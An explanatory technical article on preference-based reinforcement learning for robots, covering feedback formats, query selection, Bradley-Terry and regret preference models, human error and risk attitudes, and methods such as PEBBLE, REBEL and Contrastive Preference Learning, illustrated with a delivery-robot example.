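The grid also favours comments. Participants could see the correct path, so they could reveal part of it by telling the agent to go above the clock. A pedestrian who knows only that a robot was rude to her can't tell it which route to take. However, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also found an advantage for comments in two other simulated tasks. In one, ten comments raised the reward of a two-jointed arm by 40%. In the other, ten comments were enough to train an agent to make an orange X on one face of a Rubik's cube, while ten comparisons brought no meaningful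 improvement. Even an agent trained on the true reward got stuck with three of the five squares correct.

Experts can give reasons faster by ticking tags than by writing them out. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of simulated off-road drives, each with tags such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness" for the preferred drive. Their reward model outputs the reward at each step and also predicts which tags the person ticked. Both outputs rely on the same internal features, so learning to predict "safe clearance" should make the reward more sensitive to clearance. They then trained the driving policy on the task's ordinary reward plus a small multiple of the learned one.

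Adding reasons to the comparisons appeared to help a great deal, but not when training also penalised large rewards and sudden changes in reward from one step to the next. Three people compared drives without knowing which policy had produced them. With two different weights on the learned reward, they favoured the policy trained on comparisons alone 33% and 23% of the time, and the policy trained with reasons as well 65% and 67% of the time. Nayak and colleagues also tested the penalty, which requires nothing extra from the person. With it, the policy was favoured 68% and 82% of the time without reasons, and 67% and 80% with them.

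So the experiment doesn't show that reasons are worth collecting once the reward model has this penalty. Combining reasons with the penalty gave the widest clearance from obstacles, but the differences were often small compared with the variation between runs. Robot navigation researchers have tried other formats, including yes/no questions in HALO and typed comments in PREDILECT.

### How long a clip should be

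A longer clip shows more of the consequences of a robot's actions. A one-second clip might show a delivery robot rolling past a parked scooter with nothing apparently wrong, but miss a woman with a pushchair stepping down into the road three seconds later. Very short clips also save less time than their length suggests, because the viewer first has to work out where the robot is and what surrounds it.

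A comparison of long clips provides at most one bit of information, and the reward model has to infer which moments determined the expert's choice. At ten decisions per second, a three-second clip contains 30 decisions and a ten-minute delivery contains 6,000.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues compared two kinds of simulated feedback, both always correct. Some agents received one score for a whole ten-step path, and others received a label for every step. After four rounds, the agents with step labels made less than half as many errors as the others. A quarter of them followed the path exactly, while none of the agents with whole-path scores did.

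Nayak and colleagues nevertheless compared whole drives. They gave both drives in a pair the same start, goal and obstacles, so the person was judging the driving and not the luck of the route. A comparison still constrains only which drive has the higher total, not how that total is distributed over the steps. Their penalty partly addresses this by discouraging the model from putting the whole total into a few erratic spikes.

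The clip should therefore be just long enough to show what the person has to judge. About a second may be enough for harsh braking, but a clip of an encounter on a narrow sidewalk needs to include the approach and what happens afterward.

### Picking the next pair

A robot records far more clips than anyone will compare, so the program should choose pairs for which the expert's answer is likely to be informative. Bıyık and colleagues choose the pair whose answer is expected to provide the most information.

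Three reward models might fit all the answers so far equally well. In one candidate pair of clips, the robot passes a scooter on the left in one clip and on the right in the other, with nobody around. All three models give a probability of 0.5 that the operator will prefer the left. In another pair, the robot either waits for the pushchair or rolls on, and the models give probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 that she will prefer waiting. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, so the program can't predict either answer.

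The expected information is

I = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty about an answer in bits. H(0.5) is 1, while H(0.1) and H(0.9) are both 0.47. For the scooter pair, I = 1 − 1 = 0. For the pushchair pair,

I = 1 − (0.47 + 1 + 0.47)/3 ≈ 0.35 bits.

All three models predict that the operator has no preference about the scooter, so either answer is equally likely under each model and would favour none of them. Her answer about the pushchair would help distinguish between the models. If she prefers waiting, their probabilities change from one third each to 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60.

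An older rule, volume removal, scores questions only by how unpredictable the answer is, so it would rate these two pairs equally. Bıyık and colleagues proved that it even counts showing the same clip twice as an optimal question. They tested both rules with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule without knowing which rule had chosen them, and people found the questions with high expected information easier. This follows from the formula, since subtracting the average of H(each prediction) penalises pairs that the person herself would be unsure about.

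The same calculation determines when to stop asking questions. The engineer sets a threshold in bits for each question, and the program stops when no remaining question is expected to provide more information than its threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 bits, the program would show the pushchair pair but not the scooter pair.

These methods depend on the candidate reward models reflecting the real uncertainty about the reward. Bıyık and colleagues' reward functions have only a few weights, so a program can sample many plausible versions. With large neural networks, engineers usually train a handful and look for pairs on which they disagree, but networks trained on the same answers may share the same mistakes. Choosing pairs by disagreement did not reliably beat choosing them at random in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 study or in a 2018 follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues.

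In another study with ten people, Hirota and colleagues compared information-based selection with random selection. Information-based selection gave slightly higher scores, but the difference in how quickly the robot learned was not statistically significant. The researchers showed 20 of only 32 available trajectories, so people must have been asked many of the same questions under both methods. Information-based selection is a good way to avoid pointless questions, but its benefit for large reward models is much less certain.

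### Starting from a demonstration

Questions can be more precise when the program already has a rough estimate of what the person wants. Bıyık and colleagues' method DemPref gets this estimate from a demonstration. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the distances to the goal and to an obstacle. The weights, ω, are unknown, and the program assigns a probability to every possible list of them.

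The demonstration sets the starting probabilities:

b₀(ω) ∝ P(ω) · exp(β · R(demonstration; ω)),

where P(ω) is the probability before any evidence, R is the total reward the demonstration would earn under those weights, and β says how far to trust the demonstrator. Each answer then multiplies the probabilities by the chance that a person with those weights would have given it.

Suppose the operator cares mostly about clearance or mostly about speed, and each possibility starts with a probability of 0.5. She drives wide around a pedestrian, which is twice as likely if she cares mostly about clearance, so the probability of clearance rises to 0.67. Then she prefers the wider of two passes. If people who care mostly about clearance make that choice 90% of the time and people who care mostly about speed make it 30% of the time, the probability of clearance rises to 0.86.

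Bıyık and colleagues prove that, under their model of the demonstrator, collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields at least as much expected information as collecting them afterward. A demonstration is equally informative at any time, but the program can choose better questions after seeing one. In simulation, one demonstration and ten comparisons matched 20 to 35 comparisons without a demonstration, depending on the task. On a simulated robot arm, however, three demonstrations gave worse results than one. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of demonstrating that task well. Poor demonstrations make the program confident in the wrong weights, which the comparisons then have to correct.

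Fifteen people trained a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged that the arm did the task better after DemPref and preferred that method for future use. Many had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard. The arm trained only on demonstrations sometimes didn't reach for the goal, because its learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the block.

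However, people did not find DemPref easier to use. The program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so participants waited more than 11 minutes over 15 questions. DemPref also chose its questions by volume removal, and one participant found it hard to tell what they were about. For their later comparison of the two selection rules, Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 candidate questions in advance, so the program only had to search a list.

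## Learning a reward function from comparisons

To fit a reward model, engineers need a formula that links an expert's choice between two clips to the rewards of the individual steps.

### From choices to scores

The reward model assigns a number r̂(o, a) to each observation and action, and a clip's total R is the sum of these numbers over its steps. To connect totals with choices, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B as

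P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)] = σ(R(A) − R(B)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function. Equal totals give 0.5. Chess ratings rest on the same idea, since the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other.

Suppose the robot waits for the pushchair in clip A, which has a total reward of 1.2, and rolls on in clip B, which has a total reward of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts a probability of 0.69 that the operator will prefer waiting.

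Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over all the comparisons:

L = −Σ [μ_A log P(A ≻ B) + μ_B log P(B ≻ A)].

Here μ_A is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if she chose B, and μ_B is the reverse. If she called the clips equally good, both are ½. Christiano and colleagues dropped the pair if she couldn't compare the clips. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if she prefers waiting and 1.17 if she prefers rolling on. Each training update raises the total score of the clip she chose and lowers that of the other, with a larger change the lower the predicted probability of her answer. Over many comparisons, the kinds of steps that keep appearing in preferred clips end up with high scores.

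### Careless answers

Now suppose the totals differ by 8, because the robot waits in one clip and hits the pushchair in the other, and the operator clicks on the collision by mistake. The model gave that answer a probability of about 0.0003, so the loss is 8.0. Christiano and colleagues expected such slips, because people sometimes err however obvious the right answer is. They assumed that people answer 10% of questions at random, which changes the prediction to

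P(A ≻ B) = 0.05 + 0.9 · σ(R(A) − R(B)).

No answer now has a probability below 0.05, and the loss for the slip is 3.0.

The error term reduces the slip's effect on training far more than it reduces the loss, which drops from 8.0 to 3.0. How much an answer changes the reward model depends on the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss changes with the difference between the totals. Without the error term, the slope for the slip is almost 1, about three times the slope for an ordinary answer with a probability of 0.69. With the error term it is 0.006, so the slip hardly affects the reward model.

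Without this correction, the operator's repeated mistakes would compress the reward. If she picks the wrong clip in 5% of even the most obvious pairs, the plain loss is smallest at a predicted probability of 0.95, which corresponds to a reward difference of only 2.9. A milder preference, such as waiting over rolling on, corresponds to 2.2 if she expresses it 90% of the time. The learned reward would then penalize a collision only slightly more than a failure to wait.

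Wrong answers do more damage in some tasks than in others. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tested how well reward-learning methods could recover a hidden safety cost from comparisons. When 10% of the answers were wrong, the error of a standard Bradley-Terry baseline rose by about 40% in simulated robot navigation (from 42.7 to 60.1) and by 20% in simulated driving. The paper's own method was far more accurate than the baseline in navigation when the answers were clean, but it lost this advantage when 30% were wrong.

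A constant error rate is also a crude model of human error. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) gives its synthetic teachers five kinds of error, including short-sighted judgements and skipped questions, which together alter 16% or 28% of the answers. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tied the errors to features of the clips, such as how similar they are. With these errors, a leading method for filtering out bad answers often did worse than a method with no filter. If an operator always misjudges fast passes, for example, her errors are consistent with each other, so a filter that removes answers inconsistent with the rest will miss them.

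### Scale and offset

Comparisons leave the scale of the reward uncertain. If every answer is consistent, scaling up the rewards always improves the fit, so training could increase them indefinitely. For example, doubling the difference of 0.8 cuts the loss from 0.37 to 0.18. Inconsistent answers prevent this, but then the scale depends on how consistent the person is. Answers from a careful operator produce larger rewards than those from a hasty colleague with the same preferences. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it does change how much the learned reward counts relative to a KL penalty or a hand-written reward.

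The offset is more troublesome. Adding a constant to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. Suppose the true reward is −1 for each step until the robot reaches the customer. A reward model that adds 2 to every step fits all the comparisons equally well, but each step now earns 1, so the policy with the highest total reward never reaches the customer.

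Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that Bradley-Terry comparisons can in principle determine the reward for every possible step. However, their proof requires unlimited answers and clips of every length. Engineers usually compare clips of equal length, and no number of these comparisons can show whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step.

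Christiano and colleagues shifted and scaled the learned rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant spread. This fixes the scale, but the offset it sets may not be the right one. They therefore also removed early endings so that every run had the same length. A constant added to every reward then changes each run's total by the same amount, so the offset no longer matters. A simulated robot that fell over stayed in the run, and the reward model had to learn that falling was bad.

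A neural network can also memorise a few hundred answers. Christiano and colleagues usually trained three reward models, each on a random sample drawn with replacement from the comparisons. They normalised the models' outputs before averaging them, because each model has its own scale and offset. For each model they held out about 37% of the comparisons, roughly the share that sampling with replacement leaves out. They adjusted a penalty on large network weights to keep the loss on the held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A much higher ratio would suggest memorisation, and a ratio near 1 would suggest that the penalty was too strong. However, the held-out comparisons come from the same pool of clips, so they may not reveal that a reward model has learned the wrong feature.

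### Judging the decisions

Carelessness doesn't always explain why people's answers contradict the true reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined two sets of human answers about a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen, and 60% of the answers in one set and 55% in the other contradicted the true reward. The paper calls this noise, but random answers would contradict the reward only about half the time. These people may have been judging something other than the reward collected during the clip.

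Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people often prefer the clip with the lower total reward. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while the second shows a car escaping an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because the scrape incurs a penalty and the crash has not happened yet, but most viewers would presumably prefer the second.

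Their alternative is that people judge how good the decisions were. Let V*(s) be the total future reward that the best policy would collect from situation s. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V*(start) − [R + V*(end)],

which is how much the clip has lost compared with the best possible behaviour. The preference model keeps the sigmoid but uses regret in place of the total:

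P(A ≻ B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A)).

Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for each step, and a person compares two clips of four steps. In the first, the robot goes from 10 steps away from the goal to 6. In the second, it goes from 6 steps away to 8. Both clips have a total reward of −4, so the summed-reward model gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The regret of the first clip is −10 − (−4 − 6) = 0, and that of the second is −6 − (−4 − 8) = 6, so the regret model gives the first clip a 0.998 probability of being preferred.

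Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 comparisons by 50 people, after excluding participants who misunderstood the task. Participants compared short routes of a delivery van on a grid. They first learned the rewards as sums of money: reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface. The average loss was 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 54%, 57% and 50%, respectively, for the answer a person gave. The regret model therefore describes these people better, but neither model predicts their individual answers well.

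The reward functions learned from these comparisons differed mainly when data were scarce. With about 90 comparisons or fewer, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, and the regret model usually performed slightly better. The data favored the summed-reward model, because Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of pairs specifically to help it. Without that batch, the summed-reward model produced policies worse than random driving.

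The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it. But an operator may wrongly believe that pedestrians always step aside, and so see nothing wrong with a robot that keeps driving towards them. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) replace V*(end), the optimal value of the final state, with the future reward the person expects. This separates what she wants from what she believes will happen.

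Regret also takes a lot of computation, because V* changes whenever training adjusts the reward function. Knox and colleagues prepared a set of policies in advance and calculated how many moves, coins and collisions each would lead to from every square. They could then approximate V* for any candidate reward by the value of the best policy in the set. This is practical on a small grid but much harder for a robot that steers from camera images.

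### Why summed reward still works

Summed-reward models have trained many successful agents, which is surprising if people judge by regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The regret of a clip is the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over its steps, where Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in situation s and behaving perfectly afterwards. If people judge by regret, a model trained on summed reward learns Q*(s, a) − V*(s) at each step. This is the advantage from COACH, measured against the best policy instead of the current one.

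In the task with a reward of −1 per step, this advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. Maximising the advantage leads to the same actions as maximising the true reward. The advantage is also easier to learn from, because it indicates immediately after each step whether the action was good. In simulated grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm needed less training with the learned advantage than with the true reward.

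The unknown offset can still cause problems when the learned advantage is used as reward. If every step scores 1.5 too high, a step away scores −0.5 and a step back scores 1.5, so the robot can go back and forth forever, gaining 1 each time. In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared a policy trained on the learned advantage as if it were reward with one that took the highest-scoring action. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of them they could predict which policy did better from whether such a loop earned a positive total.

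To address this, they let clips continue after a run has ended, with the reward fixed at zero. A clip in which the robot arrives after two steps and then stands still now helps determine the offset, because adding a constant would raise the score of the driving steps but not of the standing ones. This moved the learned values closer to the right offset but did not fully correct them. Summed reward remains the usual assumption, according to *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a model between the two.

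### Asking people to judge differently

Engineers can also try to influence people to choose between clips in the way the preference model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery grid in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Showing people each clip's total reward or regret shifted their choices towards the measure shown, but calculating either number requires the true reward, which is what engineers are trying to learn. Training people to calculate one of the two measures also worked on the same grid, with ten people per group. When they moved to an unfamiliar task, training in total reward still had an effect but training in regret did not, perhaps because calculating regret tired them.

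Changing the question takes less effort. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for one group and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for another. With nine people per group, only the question about outcomes produced a statistically significant shift, and it was small.

Training people to judge by total reward brought their answers closer to the summed-reward model, but the reward functions learned from those answers performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity that totals leave in the reward. Regret therefore seems the better target of the two models, at least when people can apply it without doing sums.

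### Lucky outcomes

The summed-reward and regret models can predict opposite preferences when a risky action happens to turn out well. Suppose a robot can either wait for a woman with a pushchair, which earns 0, or roll past her too fast. Rolling past earns 2 if she steps aside and −50 if there is a collision, which happens 10% of the time, so its expected reward is −3.2. In a clip where she steps aside, its total reward is 2, and the summed-reward model predicts that a viewer will prefer it to waiting with a probability of 0.88. Regret, calculated with Q*, is 3.2 for rolling past whether or not there is a collision, so the regret model predicts that the viewer will prefer waiting with a probability of 0.96.

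Preferring the lucky clip doesn't have to mislead the reward model, as long as people also see collisions and the model scores what actually happened. Reinforcement learning can then average over good and bad outcomes. But the average depends on the sizes of the rewards, and people's comparisons show only their order, even when perfectly consistent. In an example from Knox and colleagues' 2022 paper, a gamble is equally likely to win or lose, losing gives a reward of −10, and refusing gives 0. People who judge by outcomes prefer winning to refusing and refusing to losing, whether a win gives 9 or 11. But on average, the gamble is better than refusing with a win of 11 and not with a win of 9.

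Occasional inconsistency in people's comparisons helps in learning a reward function. Skalse and colleagues show that if people err more often when two clips are close in value, we can infer how far apart the values are from how often people make mistakes. This depends on mistakes following the assumed formula, and mistakes from real carelessness may not.

Regret has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the average reward across outcomes, not on the reward for each one. For example, in a simulator, half the pedestrians might step aside when the robot rolls on, which is worth 4, while half don't, which is worth −6. The average is −1, so a reward of −1 for both outcomes would produce exactly the same regrets. On a real sidewalk where 90% step aside, the true average is 3, but the learned reward still gives −1. Skalse and colleagues prove that no data computed from Q* can rule out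 such errors when the environment changes.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting judgements of both outcomes and decisions, since someone can prefer winning a lottery to losing it and still think buying the ticket was a mistake. Getting people to separate the two is difficult. In a version of the delivery grid with tunnels that led to random exits, asking about "better decision-making" had no significant effect. A question meant to draw attention to where the van ended up moved answers towards regret instead.

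### Attitudes to risk

Even people who know the odds don't always choose the option with the highest average payoff. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of choosing between a certain $100 and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, but people tend to take the $100. Cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics, describes such choices by giving extra weight to losses and to rare events. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and a 1% chance of a loss counts as about 6%.

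This can distort a learned reward. Suppose a robot that keeps rolling has a 99% chance of earning a reward of 1 and a 1% chance of a collision, which has a reward of −20. The average reward is 0.79, so a person who judges by averages would prefer rolling to waiting, which earns 0. Under prospect theory, rolling has a value of about −0.8, so a person would prefer to wait. A reward model that assumes people judge by averages could fit this choice only with a collision penalty above 99. That penalty would be wrong where collisions are more likely, because people exaggerate a 10% chance much less in proportion, treating it as about 17%.

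In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulation of a robot among pedestrians in corridors, doorways and open spaces. For each of the robot's seven possible actions in each scene, they simulated 50 possible outcomes and recorded five features, including clearance, progress and collisions. Synthetic teachers compared the actions either by averaging over the outcomes or by using prospect theory. One Bradley-Terry learner assumed that teachers averaged, and another assumed that they used prospect theory.

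Each learner chose better actions when its assumption matched the teacher. With prospect-theory teachers, the matching learner kept improving with more comparisons, while the averaging learner's error stayed higher. With averaging teachers, the averaging learner did better because the other learner's extra parameters made learning less efficient. No people took part, so the experiment shows how much a wrong assumption worsens the choice of actions, but not how often the assumption would be wrong for real users. The teachers also had access to all 50 outcomes, whereas a person watching a clip sees one.

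In an online survey inspired by the COVID-19 pandemic, reported in *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments* (2023), 82 participants chose paths for a robot through a grocery store where possibly infected shoppers might cough at them. Prospect theory fitted their choices better than averaging did, and most gave more weight to risk than to time. Their attitude to other risks, such as a robot brushing past a pushchair, may differ. In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), Lin, Yang and colleagues ran a pilot study of people physically coupled to a robot that sometimes helped and sometimes disturbed them. Responses to the same probabilities varied widely from person to person, so a single set of risk parameters may not suit everyone.

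## Training the policy on the learned reward

Once a reward model can score any step, the policy can in principle learn by ordinary reinforcement learning, as if the reward were written by hand. But the reward keeps changing during training because people continue comparing clips, and its scores are reliable only for behaviour similar to the clips they have compared.

### Acting, asking and refitting in parallel

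In the 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues, the policy trains on the current reward model while a person compares clips of the policy's recent behaviour and supervised learning refits the reward model to those comparisons.

The processes run at the same time. While the operator compares two clips, the robot keeps training with the latest reward model, and her answer affects that training a little later.

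Christiano and colleagues used policy-gradient algorithms, which work well when the reward changes during training. These algorithms collect a batch of experience, use it to adjust the policy and then discard it, so they don't reuse outdated scores. However, they need a huge amount of experience. The Atari agents trained for 50 million steps, which at 15 steps per second is about 39 days of play. This took about a day on a computer, but a physical robot can't be sped up in the same way.

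The questions came thick and fast at first. For simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons showed a random policy, before training began. After T frames of training, the rate of questions was proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000),

so it had halved after two million frames and halved again after six million. Early answers give the policy something sensible to aim for, and later ones correct the reward model in situations that only a better policy reaches. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues also trained the reward model on the first 500 comparisons before starting reinforcement learning, because a policy that chases an untrained reward model may never recover. They then trained it on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that new answers carried enough weight.

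### What the comparisons achieved

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on 1,400 answers from a synthetic teacher did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward. On all but one task, human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful. The exception was a four-legged robot, which learned better from people because they had been told to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

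Each of the human results comes from a single run, and one of the researchers answered the questions for two of the eight tasks. The contractors who answered the rest had detailed guidance. For a one-legged hopping robot, for example, they were to favour movement to the right and use height as a tiebreaker, so they were passing on a goal that somebody had already put into words. They were also told to choose the clip "in which better things happen", which steers people towards judging outcomes, as the summed-reward model assumes they do.

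Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were mixed. Agents trained on synthetic answers matched or came close to those trained on the true reward in Pong and BeamRider, but never did in Breakout or Space Invaders. Agents trained on human answers usually did as well as those trained on synthetic ones or slightly worse. In Qbert, they never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human answers beat those trained on the true reward with a similar algorithm. Random driving rarely overtakes another car, so the game's score gives an untrained agent little to learn from, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

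Christiano and colleagues also taught behaviours for which no reward existed. The hopping robot learned to do one backflip after another from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. In Enduro, the agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons, though changes in the background disrupted this behaviour. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged the results from video.

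These experiments took little human time. Contractors answered a typical question in three to five seconds, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36, compared with about $25 for computing. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing human time further was already bringing diminishing returns. This conclusion applies to simulators, where generating experience costs almost nothing.

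### Rallies that never end

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. Gathering all the comparisons at the start caused the most revealing failure. In Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and they repeated the same shots in endless rallies.

Agents at the start of training presumably miss the ball often and seldom score, so a reward model trained on comparisons of their clips can learn that missing is bad without learning much about winning. An endless rally then earns a high learned reward. A few comparisons between such a rally and a winning shot might have fixed this, but the collection of comparisons had stopped by then. The synthetic teacher made no mistakes in its answers, so the problem was the timing of the comparisons and the choice of clips.

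Replacing the clips with single frames also worsened the robots' performance, and matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. Longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame. Very short clips save little viewing time, so Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length beyond which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length.

They also tried training the reward model to predict each clip's exact total reward, which should be more informative than a comparison. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than using comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. In Atari, neither method was consistently better.

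### Reusing stored experience

Off-policy algorithms need less experience than policy-gradient ones because they store every step and learn from it repeatedly. But the stored steps keep the scores that old reward models gave them. Suppose a robot rolls past pushchairs 500 times in its first hours of practice, and the early reward model scores each pass 0.3. After more comparisons, a new model scores such a pass −0.8. If the old scores aren't replaced, the robot trains on 500 passes at 0.3 and only a few at −0.8, so it keeps rolling past pushchairs.

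*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solved this by rescoring the entire store every time the reward model changed. Rescoring takes some computation but no robot or human time.

They also changed what happens before the first question. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and a person learns little from comparing two clips of twitching. PEBBLE therefore begins with a period of exploration, in which the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations:

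r = log(distance to the k-th nearest stored situation).

The agent earns a high reward for reaching a situation unlike anything in the store, so it tries a wide range of movements, and the first clips differ in ways that people can judge. This takes only 10,000 steps in simulation. A robot that sought out unfamiliar situations on a sidewalk would be dangerous, so engineers would have to run this phase in a simulator or start from demonstrations instead.

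On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE used 1,400 answers from a synthetic teacher and matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. A modernised version of the 2017 method performed worse than the same method trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. On the hardest task, walking on four legs, rescoring improved performance substantially and exploration improved it further. Choosing questions by the reward model's uncertainty also helped on that task, but not on the two simpler ones.

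Lee and colleagues then made the comparisons themselves, and taught a hopping robot to do a backflip with 50 of them, where the 2017 system had needed 900. The two experiments used robots from different benchmark suites and had no common measure of a good backflip, so the ratio is only rough. In another test, a two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's own reward earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. Lee and colleagues used 200 comparisons to train it to use both legs.

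### Limiting how far the policy drifts

Going back to people with new questions is one defence against a policy that finds flaws in the reward model. Another is to limit how far the policy can move from behaviour that is already known to be acceptable, usually with a KL penalty. For a single decision, the best policy under this penalty takes the anchor policy's probability for each action, multiplies it by

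exp(r / λ),

and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here r is the learned reward for the action and λ is the weight on the penalty.

Suppose the anchor waits for a pushchair with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise rolls on, and the learned reward is 1 higher for waiting than for rolling on. With λ at 5, the trained policy waits with a probability of 0.23, so the learned reward has almost no effect. With λ at 0.5 the probability is 0.65, and with λ at 0.05 it is practically 1. If the anchor never waits, the trained policy never waits either, whatever the value of λ.

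Choosing λ seems to be harder for robots than for chatbots. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robot arms with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, and found it very sensitive to this weight. They suspect that continuous actions make the penalty unstable and that long tasks make it harder to estimate how good each action was.

*REBEL* (Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues, 2023) changes how the reward model is trained instead of restraining the policy. It adds a term to the training objective equal to λ times the total learned reward that the current policy would collect. The term is meant to make the reward model take into account the policy whose behaviour it will score, which ordinary fitting does not do.

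It is unclear whether this term is meant to lower or raise the reward for the current policy's behaviour. The formula derived in the paper subtracts the total from the fit to human answers, so it discourages the reward model from giving high scores to whatever the policy currently does. That would be a sensible guard against reward hacking. But the paper describes the term as favouring a reward under which the current policy scores higher, and so keeping the new reward close to the previous one.

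Chakraborty and colleagues found that agents trained with REBEL earned a higher true reward than those trained with PEBBLE on simulated walking and running tasks. They used synthetic teachers that made some human-like mistakes, and averaged each result over three runs. They compared the methods only on true reward, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from less reward hacking.

### Training without further practice

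A delivery robot can't safely drive towards pushchairs a few thousand times to find out how the reward model scores this. When practice is unsafe, engineers can train the policy on a fixed dataset of recorded trajectories and comparisons. This approach, called offline reinforcement learning, needs no robot time beyond the recordings.

Working from fixed data can also save human time. *SPLC* (2026), which deals with robots in crowds, gives the burden of constantly questioning people as a reason to do so. Its method also generates the comparisons automatically from written criteria, so nobody has to make them by hand. However, somebody again has to write down what good manners are, which comparisons were meant to avoid.

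The endless Pong rallies came from collecting all the human feedback in advance. They don't rule out fixed datasets, because the Pong agent was free to explore far beyond the clips used to train its reward model. Offline methods keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, where some data supports the reward model's predictions. However, the policy is then unlikely to learn manoeuvres that are missing from the data, such as pulling in behind a scooter if no recorded robot ever did so.

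A compromise is to learn from demonstrations first and ask for comparisons once the robot is running. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports this order theoretically by proving a bound on the total reward lost while learning online. The bound approaches zero as the number of demonstrations approaches infinity. This supports putting effort into good demonstrations, though it doesn't show how many hours of driving are enough.

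### Skipping the reward model

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning on it involves several networks that can each go wrong. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), a method from Hejna and colleagues, trains only the policy, directly on the comparisons.

It starts from a version of reinforcement learning that gives the agent a small bonus for keeping its choices random. In this setting, the best policy π* and its advantage A* are tied together:

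A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s),

where α sets the size of the bonus. For example, if α is 1 and waiting is worth 1 more than rolling, the best policy waits with a probability of 0.73 and rolls with a probability of 0.27. The difference between the logarithms of these probabilities is 1, so the policy already contains the information that a separate model of the advantage would provide.

The regret model of preference predicts people's choices from the sum of A* over each clip. Replacing A* with α log π gives a loss that contains nothing but the policy. If A is the clip that the person chose and B the other one, then, leaving out the discount on later steps,

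L = −Σ log σ( α Σ_A log π(a | o) − α Σ_B log π(a | o) ).

The outer sum runs over the comparisons, and the inner sums run over the steps of each clip. Training makes the actions in chosen clips more probable relative to those in rejected clips.

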